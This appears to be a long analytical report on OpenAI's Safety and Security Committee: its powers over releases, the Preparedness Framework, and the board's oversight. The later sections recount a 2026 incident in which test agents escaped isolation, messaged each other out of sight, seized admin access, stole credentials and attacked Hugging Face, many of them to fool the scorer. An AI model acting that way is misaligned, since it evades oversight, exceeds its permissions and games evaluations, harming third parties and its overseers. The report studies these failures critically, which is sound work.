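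This is the easiest case for the committee, since it involves both deployment and the security of a model. The members could block the launch until the company had limited access to the weights to, say, 30 people and required a second person to approve any copying. A halt would not itself protect the weights, but a company eager to launch would have a strong reason to fix the problem quickly.

The committee might not know about the 300 employees. OpenAI promised to brief it on "safety evaluations" before major releases, but such an evaluation could cover the model's behavior without mentioning who can access its files. Someone would have to ask about access, and Kolter probably would, since he named the security of model weights among his concerns in his interview with O'Brien.

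#### An executive who uses an unreleased model without logs

An executive uses an unreleased model for advice on personal investments and has told an administrator to turn off logging for that account.

This seems to concern the development and deployment of models, though the company could call it only a matter of staff conduct. Rules about who may use an unfinished model, and who keeps the records, are security practices in model development. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also applies to models deployed internally, as Not For Private Gain observed, so the company cannot easily claim that deployment starts with the public release.

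The committee could require logs that executives cannot turn off, with copies sent to someone outside management. The approval right would not help, because the executive never asked for approval. The committee has no stated power to punish or dismiss anyone. The company's board would have to do that, or the nonprofit's board could replace the company's directors.

The committee would find it much harder to learn of such misuse than to decide what to do about it. There is no log, and the executive would not put the matter in the board papers that Kolter receives. The committee would depend on the administrator to come forward, and the memorandum does not give employees a protected way to contact the committee. OpenAI has had a whistleblower hotline since March 2024, but the memorandum does not require the company to pass reports to the committee.

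#### An intrusion when no release is pending

A hacker gets into the company's messaging system and reads researchers' discussions of new training methods. OpenAI has no launch planned for months.

The discussions concern model development, so the committee could claim oversight of the security practices that failed. It would have a weaker claim over an incident like the 2025 data theft from the supplier Mixpanel, because that theft had little to do with building or releasing models.

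With no release to halt, the committee would have to rely on its power to require mitigation measures. It could tell the company to reset passwords, split up the discussion channels and hire outside investigators. The company would have to obey only if these steps counted as "mitigation measures", which the memorandum does not define. The company might argue that the term covers only safeguards for a particular model.

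The committee probably couldn't make the company report the theft to the police either. OpenAI's executives chose not to tell the police about the intrusion of early 2023. They did tell the board, and if they told the company's directors about a theft today, Kolter would be entitled to the same information. But the memorandum sets no deadline for telling the directors, so a hacker could do a lot of damage between quarterly meetings before they found out.

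#### A risky training run

A model still in training starts finding ways around the limits on its test environment. Researchers want to continue the run because it has cost a lot of money and the model is improving quickly.

Training is plainly part of model development, so the committee's oversight covers it, but it is unclear what the committee could order. The phrase "up to and including halting the release" can be read to mean that halting a release is the most drastic step available. On that reading, the committee could not stop a training run and could only warn that it would not approve the finished model.

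A broader reading makes more sense of the agreement. Pausing a training run is an obvious way to mitigate a risk that arises during it. If the committee could act only at release, oversight of development would often come too late, because a model can escape its test environment or be stolen before anyone decides to launch it. Continuing the run is also a company action relating to safety, so the approval right could cover it. If the committee had never approved training runs before the restructuring, the company's best counterargument would be that the words "current practice" exclude them.

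OpenAI promised in 2024 to send the committee regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models. Those reports could reveal the problem if someone writes one during the training run. Publishing the contract would help with this case more than the other three, because a single sentence in it could show whether the committee can stop a training run.

### What supporters and critics made of the agreements

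Jennings said that OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". Delaware Senator Chris Coons wrote that he was "thrilled" and that the agreement ensured nonprofit control while giving OpenAI the flexibility to compete (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). Both had an interest in the deal's success, since Jennings had negotiated it and Coons was also praising his state's standing in corporate law.

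Robert Bartlett, a professor of law and business at Stanford, had no such role. He told CalMatters, a news organization that covers California politics, that the committee would have a "pretty active role" under the deal, with rights to control safety procedures and halt releases. According to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, he wanted to know who would be on the committee, how active they would be and what relationship they would have with OpenAI. His questions are reasonable because the memorandum covers these points only for the chair.

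Most critics focused on the overlap between the two boards. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest". Steven Adler, who used to lead a product safety team at OpenAI, thought the committee needed more independence to work effectively. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent".

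Three of the committee's four members in October 2025 were also company directors, and this overlap let them question managers directly and vote on the company's budget. But it also made them responsible for the company's commercial success, which they had to set aside when considering safety or security. OpenAI promised annual training on these duties for anyone serving on both boards, but training cannot make directors indifferent to a stock market launch they have spent a year preparing.

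The most detailed assessment came from Not For Private Gain, which judged the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the original plan. It called the approval right the most important improvement. It wrote that the committee's powers appeared broad but were either poorly defined or defined in documents outsiders could not read. It also thought part-time directors could not realistically oversee a company with thousands of employees, and wanted the committee to have full-time staff and expert consultants. Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode, who signed the assessment, told O'Brien he was "cautiously optimistic" if the committee could hire staff, but said the commitments might otherwise "just be the words on paper".

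Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, was more dismissive, calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. "Illusory" goes too far, since the agreements give the committee powers a court could enforce. But his point about the lack of evidence was harder to rebut from the public record in October 2025. Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, and said its proceedings were confidential. He first answered publicly in May 2026, under oath.

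## September 2024 to May 2026: how the committee used its power over releases

The committee's first known review of a release was of o1, a model that OpenAI launched in preview in September 2024. OpenAI announced that month that the members had examined its criteria for deciding whether o1 was fit to launch, along with the results of the model's safety evaluations. It did not disclose their conclusions or whether they asked for changes.

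Altman was probably still a member of the committee when it did the review. OpenAI described the review in the past tense but wrote that the committee "will become" independent, and the board had signed its consent concerning the committee only the day before. So managers most likely helped assess a model that their own staff had built and tested.

The standard for o1 came from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Under this policy, staff rated each model low, medium, high or critical, both with and without safeguards, in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act autonomously. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards.

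The security OpenAI promised depended on a model's score without safeguards. If that score was high or critical, OpenAI promised to adapt its security to prevent theft of the model. It made no such promise for models that scored medium, so the committee's members could have fully followed the policy for those models without asking who could copy the weights.

### From test results to a launch

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the beta version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The 2025 version covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. The framework deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

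Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The decision to release it would go through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, so that refusals do not hide what it can do. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report.
2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the results are unclear, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by outside experts.
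3. If the model has reached High, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, how well the protections work and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends a release, more testing, or a release with stronger safeguards or under different conditions. It tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".
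5. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to launch and accepts any remaining risk.
6. The committee can review the decision.

The Safety Advisory Group is a weak check on the chief executive. Leadership appoints its members and chair for limited terms and can make decisions without the group's participation. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". The committee is therefore the first body in the process whose members are not appointed by company management.

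Under the policy, the committee "will be given visibility into processes, and can review decisions". It can also "require reports and information from OpenAI Leadership" where the board's oversight role makes this necessary. The full board "may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action".

Read literally, the policy gives the committee less power than OpenAI had announced. The members can review a decision, but the company does not have to wait for them, and the power to reverse it belongs to a board that includes Altman. A reversal after launch would also come too late to prevent some harms. But the right to require reports is better than the briefings OpenAI promised in 2024, because the members can choose the subject. They could ask for a list of everyone able to copy a model's weights, for instance. The restructuring agreements of October 2025 gave the committee itself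 the power to halt a release, but, as Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out, OpenAI did not add this power to the policy.

OpenAI had also said in September 2024 that the committee would approve its new safety framework. The 2025 policy does not mention this approval and sends proposed changes to the Safety Advisory Group and then to leadership. The committee may have approved the text anyway, but the policy lets the chief executive change the standards that the committee is supposed to hold him to.

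The new standards are also harder for a director to check. Under the beta version, OpenAI could not release a model that still scored high with its safeguards on. Since April 2025, it can release a model rated High if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for the change, since a model can keep a dangerous ability and still be safe to release if monitoring reliably catches people who try to use it. But judging whether safeguards are sufficient takes more expertise and time than comparing a score with a limit.

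Under the policy, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and conclude that the overall risk does not meaningfully increase. Commercial pressure would be strongest in this situation, but the policy gives the committee no special role in it.

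### Security controls for High and Critical models

A High rating in any of the three categories triggers the same set of security controls. The other requirements vary.

| Category | At High | At Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls |
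| Cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against the model itself causing harm before large-scale internal use | The same halt |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls only | The same halt |

OpenAI promises to strictly limit access to every model, but it requires the full set of controls only for models that reach High. That set includes access based on job and need, access logs, separated networks, encryption, staff on call around the clock and audits by outside firms. More than one person must approve changes to critical infrastructure.

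OpenAI's 2025 policy requires segmentation and round-the-clock monitoring for its most capable models, measures the company was only "pursuing" in 2024. The committee could therefore cite the policy as a reason to delay a launch if OpenAI could not show that the controls protecting a High model's weights worked.

These controls are supposed to be in place while OpenAI develops a High model, not just when it releases one. But the main tests come before deployment, so the company could discover late that a model needed more protection. OpenAI tries to avoid this by starting work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and by testing some models during training. How well this works depends on how accurately OpenAI forecasts a model's capabilities.

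The controls are also loosely worded. OpenAI does not say how many people may have access to a High model's weights or what kind of attacker the controls should stop. Access to a model "may require additional approvals". Assessments of the controls go to OpenAI's leadership, and the item on oversight mentions only management. The committee's members would have to ask for the assessments, which they are entitled to do.

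OpenAI had not yet written any standards for Critical models. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed this among its concerns, along with the thresholds themselves, especially the one for cybersecurity. The promise to halt development is less strict than it sounds, because the halt lasts only until OpenAI specifies what a Critical model needs, and leadership decides when it has done that.

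In the 2023 version, OpenAI counted a model as critical if it could copy itself out of the company's systems under existing security. In the 2025 version, it moved autonomous replication to a list of subjects for further research because it thought the threat was not yet well enough understood. But it warned that a model with strong cyber skills and enough autonomy might get around the isolation and monitoring that OpenAI's other safeguards depended on.

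### Kolter's testimony

On May 12, 2026, Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, and that this also delayed a model. He said there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority. Lopatto and Field (2026) also reported the two formal requests in their trial coverage for The Verge.

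As a director of the organization on trial, Kolter had a reason to present its oversight as active. But he was under oath, and OpenAI's records could have disproved a false number.

The testimony suggests that the committee did more than the 2025 policy requires. Kolter spoke of a "final review", and a request for data can delay a model only if the company waits for the committee to finish. OpenAI seems to have treated the review as a step before launch for at least some models.

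The public does not know which two models the committee delayed, how long the delays lasted, or what OpenAI changed before releasing the models. It is also unclear whether the delays came before or after the October 2025 restructuring, which changed the legal consequences of the company refusing a delay.

Security may not have been the reason for either delay. In a November 2025 interview with O'Brien, Kolter said the committee's job covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues". His examples, any of which could have delayed a model, included AI agents that leak data after reading malicious text, theft of model weights, help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the effects of chatbots on people's mental health.

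Kolter also told the court that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI. Lopatto and Field reported that he listed teams for guardrails and evaluations, preparedness, alignment, the rules for model behavior, and investigations. These teams mostly study how models behave or try to make them behave well. The list does not include the staff who protect the model weights from theft, so the figure is of little use for judging OpenAI's security.

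### Early influence or deference?

The committee formally delayed releases only twice in about 20 months, perhaps because it is so influential that it rarely needs to make a formal request. Staff who expect a question about access to the weights have good reason to fix the problem before the members meet. The "many other times" that Kolter says the committee held up models to ask for data fit this explanation, since a committee that approved everything it received would not keep doing that.

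The committee may also have had few dangerous models to delay at first. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. If so, the independent committee had little reason to stop a launch on those grounds during its first seven months.

But a committee that usually defers to the company could produce the same numbers. It might request data only because a report was incomplete, then approve the model once the missing pages arrived. The lack of pushback from executives could mean that they respect the committee, or only that its requests were easy to satisfy.

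The members also had little time and little help. In December 2024 and January 2025 alone, OpenAI published safety reports on o1, the video generator Sora and the web-browsing agent Operator. Four part-time directors would have struggled to examine them all in depth. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that any of its staff supported oversight of the company.

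Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research staff, so he may not have had the committee in mind. Still, "grantmaking organization" was a strange description of a nonprofit that can halt the company's releases.

The committee also could not delay a release it had not heard about, and Kolter could not count any decisions that bypassed it. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported for Futurism. That board was separate from Kolter's committee, and her testimony does not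 show that anyone misled the committee.

The testimony shows that the committee had power in practice, and that its members probably did not defer to the company on everything. It does not show whether they found problems the company had missed, which is what would make their review worth having.

The best evidence of the committee's influence would be a record of what changed after its members asked questions. If OpenAI had cut the number of people with access to a model's weights because of a question from Kolter, that would show early influence, even without a formal delay. It would also help to know how long the two formal delays lasted, because waiting two days for a document is very different from spending two months on better access controls, and whether leadership ever launched a model against the Safety Advisory Group's advice and what the committee then did.

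Blumenthal's question to Altman about rejected recommendations could also help. A list of them would show that committee members had disagreed with management. If OpenAI answered that there were none, that could mean either that the company always listened or that the committee never asked for anything difficult. To tell which, the senator would need to see the recommendations that OpenAI accepted.

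In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the accusation. Outsiders do not know whether the committee reviewed the model or raised the same objection.

### A second framework

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026, about two weeks after Kolter testified. It explains how the company complies with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. The new document applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties.

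There are practical reasons to keep the Preparedness Framework separate from the framework OpenAI publishes to comply with the law. The laws have their own definitions of risk and apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, while OpenAI wants to be able to change its own policy as the science develops. But California can fine a company for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53, so a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may be easier to abandon.

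Not For Private Gain called the new framework "watered-down" and listed four things it omits or weakens. The most serious is the promise to stop developing a Critical model. The Preparedness Framework and the new framework describe a model with the highest level of cyber capability in almost the same words, as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development of such a model until the company has suitable standards, while the new framework allows development to continue if OpenAI considers the remaining risk acceptable.

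The criticism is also fair for models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Preparedness Framework applies to significant internal agents, but the new framework covers internal use just "in some cases", for risks from models that get around oversight.

The other two differences are smaller. OpenAI now says that it "may solicit" outside input on risks and safeguards, but its earlier promise of outside testing was also conditional, applying only when OpenAI thought a model warranted it and when testing was "available and feasible". The new framework also includes less about the Safety Advisory Group's responsibilities, though it refers readers to the older policy for how OpenAI makes release decisions.

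In some ways the new framework is broader. It covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than thousands of casualties. It adds harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model as risk categories, although OpenAI describes much of its approach to them as exploratory.

Its section on security is also more specific about weights and insiders. OpenAI lists approval by more than one person and detailed logs among the protections for unreleased weights, and doesn't limit either to High models. It also says it screens employees and contractors, monitors for unusual activity, and runs models in isolated environments that restrict outgoing connections by default. "Watered-down" therefore fairly describes the rules on halting development, but not the ones on security.

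The new framework mentions the committee only in connection with changes to the document. OpenAI will present material updates to the committee "for oversight", which again falls short of the approval promised in 2024, and the company's legal department manages the process. The board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees these risks for the purposes of EU rules. The committee's role in releases still depended on the Preparedness Framework of April 2025.

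## July and August 2026: the Hugging Face incident and the committee

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI models left their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person directed the attack. The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, and many were looking for a way to cheat on tasks they could not solve.

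OpenAI employees had seen signs of trouble for weeks. The company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published on August 26, gives dates for most of these signs and for the decisions that followed. There is no public evidence that any of those decisions reached the committee before the attack.

### What staff noticed and decided

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
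|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training left a message for other agents in a shared internal system | No known response |
| About May 26 | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Agents took administrator control of the shared system and probed the research network | After an alert about the probing, on-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
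| July 4–6 | Heavy agent activity crashed the shared system | Staff discovered the administrator-level break-in, took the system offline and rebuilt it |
| July 7 | | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again | No known response |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | No known response |
| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer |
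| July 19 | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | After an alert, staff began stopping the tests |
| July 20–21 | | OpenAI connected its models to the attack, told Hugging Face and informed the public |

The June 27 advice that the test could continue is the hardest to defend, because the on-call staff had already traced the activity to the hacking test. They could also see that agents were leaving each other messages in the shared system and using it to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI did not explain in the technical report why the staff thought the test could continue, or who received their advice. It left the episode out of *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the shorter account it published the same day.

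One team had seen agents' messages in late May, and the on-call staff had seen them in June. But OpenAI wrote that on July 5 and 6, after the July 4 outage, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. Staff closed the flaw they had found, and the tests resumed on July 7. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC that night.

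Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, merged two events in reporting that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. According to the technical report, the May activity occurred during training, and the advice to let a test continue came a month later. This sequence is slightly more favorable to OpenAI, because nobody is known to have considered stopping anything in May. It also means the company had a month to investigate before the June alert.

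Hugging Face's announcement of the attack on July 16 did not lead OpenAI to suspect its own models. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 20, while investigating its own alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored. By then Hugging Face had already gone to the police, as Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*.

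### The extent of the attack

OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the same investigation, attributes roughly 5 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers with more safeguards.

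At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 servers, collected credentials and copied four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they gained full administrator access to a research cluster, a group of linked computers, on July 19. They also read 956 passwords, keys and other credentials that programs use to reach other systems. Some belonged to the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Staff later removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

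OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or its products. It did not say in the technical report whether any of the 956 credentials could have given access to the storage that holds model weights. A committee responsible for overseeing the protection of those weights would have good reason to ask OpenAI about this.

### Separation between systems

Weak separation inside the research environment helped the agents. Many tests that OpenAI meant to run independently used the same login to a shared system, so agents in one test could find what agents in another had left there. Under the principle of least privilege, each test would have had its own access and been unable to see the others. OpenAI removed the shared login from new research work only after the July outage.

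It had also relied heavily on restricting where programs could connect. It acknowledged in the technical report that blocking direct access "proved insufficient" when a program can reach another system that has its own connection.

The separation between research and products seems to have worked better, since the agents took over a research cluster but apparently never reached customers' conversations. That finding comes from OpenAI, and METR and Redwood did not examine the extent of the break-in.

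### Alerts and the response to them

OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts on three weekend days, June 27, July 5 and July 19, and staff investigated each time. The company therefore had some form of round-the-clock cover, which the committee had recommended strengthening in 2024, but problems arose after the alerts.

The July 19 alert came at 12:03 UTC, or 5:03 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco. Agents read the 956 credentials two hours and 40 minutes later. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after the alert. More analysts on that shift might have shortened the delay, but probably would not have changed the outcome on June 27, when the people on call already understood much of what was happening.

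OpenAI lists no alerts between the restart on July 7 and July 19, although its agents were attacking another company for part of that time. It had tools that check models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI has since calculated that the current version of these tools would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the page would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test.

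This is weaker evidence about the 2024 recommendations than it may seem, because those measures were aimed mainly at people. An employee who wants to copy model weights has one account and has to get past colleagues' approvals, while OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which found previously unknown software flaws. The incident shows that a skilled human intruder who reached the same cluster could have found the same 956 credentials. It does not show whether an employee could steal weights, whether the clearances for individual projects work, or whether OpenAI hired the analysts it had promised.

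### OpenAI's defense and its critics

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that it "should never have occurred". It attributed the models' behavior to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their own work. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. It later ran one of its customer safeguards on records of the attack, and it flagged many of the dangerous actions.

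OpenAI pointed to the benefit of hindsight when discussing the missed signs. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the shorter account that they "should have".

Not For Private Gain concluded that the attack was "foreseeable and avoidable", citing the June 27 advice, the quick restart and the missing reasoning monitors. It also quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

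Evidence published in September weakened the appeal to hindsight. Two employees had emailed executives months before the attack with concerns that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times investigation republished in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time. In response to the article, OpenAI said that it takes safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them.

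If the Times described the emails correctly, the executives' answer also raises a legal issue under the mission-only rule in the restructuring agreements. That rule applies to directors, and the article does not say that a director wrote the reply. But a release schedule is the kind of commercial reason the rule was meant to exclude. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, argued that OpenAI should replace its management and that the board should be liable if it did nothing.

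Calling the incident "avoidable" seems fair. By July 5, OpenAI knew that models under test had taken administrator control of one of its systems, and it chose to restart the tests two days later. "Foreseeable" is fair in a narrower sense. OpenAI had warned in its Preparedness Framework that models might get around their isolation, and its models had already done so by the time of the restart, though nobody could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

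### The repair plan

OpenAI's plan covers monitoring, incident response, model training and the security of its research systems. In training, OpenAI intends to reward models for stopping safely when a task is broken, and to teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents. The rest of the plan relates more directly to the committee's 2024 recommendations. OpenAI had put some of it into effect by August 26.

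| Area | In effect by August 26 | Still in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | A technical block on internet access for high-risk work, except through one controlled service | Restricting connections from all research clusters to approved destinations; stronger isolation for programs that models write |
| Monitoring | Checks on models' reasoning during training and tests that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | The same checks wherever a model has tools; a common standard of monitoring across research systems |
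| Incident response | Automatic pages to researchers and security engineers; a 30-minute limit for the most severe alerts | Rules on which behavior staff must escalate and who can stop or restart a test; a tool for halting tests across the company |

The 30-minute limit is the most useful change. When the reasoning monitors raise one of their most severe alerts, on-call staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, the test continued until someone decided to stop it. If the new rule had covered the July 19 alert, staff would have had to pause the tests by about 12:33 UTC, more than two hours before the agents read the credentials. The rule would also have required a pause on June 27, because the activity was real, provided OpenAI classed the alert as severe.

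This is also more precise than anything in the security recommendations of 2024. A director could ask for a list of severe alerts and check how long staff took to respond to each. The rest of the plan, like the earlier recommendations, has no completion dates, and OpenAI did not promise an outside check of the finished work. Several items listed under "Changes made" were unfinished, and OpenAI wrote that it "is developing" them.

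OpenAI accepted some delay to make repairs. It paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. It also shut down the internal research model and locked away its weights. On August 26, its largest planned training run was still on hold, pending more evidence that its safeguards worked. OpenAI restarted its largest run two days later, as Not For Private Gain noted. The company had had more than a month to prepare by then, so the restart may not have been hasty. But the public cannot tell what evidence persuaded OpenAI, or whether the committee saw it.

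### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, largely with the help of AI. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. Their work is the best outside evidence on why the agents joined the attack. Many of the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway, mostly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

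OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period covered as July 7 to 13. METR wrote that OpenAI had set the start at June 26, but that nearly all the records it reviewed dated from July 7 or later. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its repair plan. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, although the investigators wrote that they had disclosed any important removals.

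The outside investigation explains the agents' decisions but not those of OpenAI's staff. No outsider has published an account of why the test continued on June 27 or who approved the restart. A coalition of AI policy groups asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation of the breach, as MacKenzie reported in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*.

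### The committee's part

OpenAI first mentioned the committee on July 21, in its public disclosure. It wrote that it was tightening controls on its infrastructure, slowing research somewhat, and was "regularly briefing our Safety and Security Committee on these controls and their impact" (OpenAI, 2026). Only two days had passed since the alert, so there cannot have been many briefings yet. This statement about the repairs is the clearest public account of what the committee heard.

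On July 24, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI repeated this on X the next day, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported. On July 28, OpenAI instead wrote that it would go over the matter with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group once the review was complete.

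OpenAI has not said whether the committee oversaw the investigation or only saw the results afterward. Overseeing it would have let the committee choose the questions, decide whom the investigators interviewed and ask them to investigate further. If it only saw the results, it could do little more than accept or reject them.

In the technical report, OpenAI ended its repair plan by stating that the investigation and repairs had been "subject to review through OpenAI’s established safety governance processes". It then described the general duties of the advisory group and the committee, without mentioning any question, objection or decision by either. In the section on the response, OpenAI wrote that teams reported regularly to "executive leadership". The company worked with outside lawyers and experts assisting them, including the security company CrowdStrike. There is no sign that the committee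 hired anyone itself. The shorter account of August 26 does not mention the committee.

Kolter does not appear to have commented publicly on the incident. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew about the May activity, the June 27 advice or the July outage before the attack, as Not For Private Gain also observed.

The committee probably did not know the whole story. The leaders who ran incident response were unaware of the message board in early July, so even a candid briefing from them would have left it out. Kolter's access to the directors' information would have helped only if someone had told the directors. OpenAI gave part of the reason in September, when it wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had at first understood the incident mainly as a security problem and only later as one of misaligned models. The committee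 is responsible for both subjects, so it is a sensible place to combine such reports, but it depends on others to send them.

The committee's powers also fit this case poorly. Its best-known power is to halt releases, but OpenAI never planned to release the model that led the attack. The approval right could have covered the July 7 restart, which was a company action relating to security, depending on a contract that OpenAI has not published. The committee could perhaps have required mitigation measures, such as running the reasoning monitors on every hacking test, if it had known that the monitors were off.

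The committee could learn more now by questioning the people who made the decisions. Employees quoted in the Times said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, handled most daily security decisions and that Altman was not closely involved, according to Yang's (2026) summary for the Chinese news site DoNews. The committee could also question the safety staff who worked on the investigation, but OpenAI had fired some of them by early October, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

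## September to December 2026: a new member, dismissed employees and outside assessors

On September 9, 2026, two weeks after OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later became a technical adviser to CAISI, the US government body that tests advanced models.

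### Christiano's reasons for joining

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, and said these were subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He thinks companies may soon automate AI research completely, which could produce years of progress within months. Companies also train their agents to get as much reward as possible, and he thinks these agents could learn to seek power and hide what they have done. He joined the board because he believes OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion".

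Christiano called his decision neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He wrote that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee does badly by that standard. Outsiders know from Kolter's testimony that it formally delayed two models, but they don't know which ones or why.

Christiano still advises CAISI, which tests OpenAI's models. The nonprofit said that in his government job he would recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This recusal deals with the most direct conflict of interest. TechCrunch doubted that it would calm concerns about the industry's influence on policy, in an article Ammon News reprinted as *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026).

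### The committee's five members

The restructuring agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. Shortly before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had not yet named one. OpenAI had added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but both also sat on the company's board and ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers.

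Christiano appears to meet the requirement because he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, as Kolter is. When OpenAI described its structure, it used that arrangement to explain what serving exclusively on the nonprofit's board would mean.

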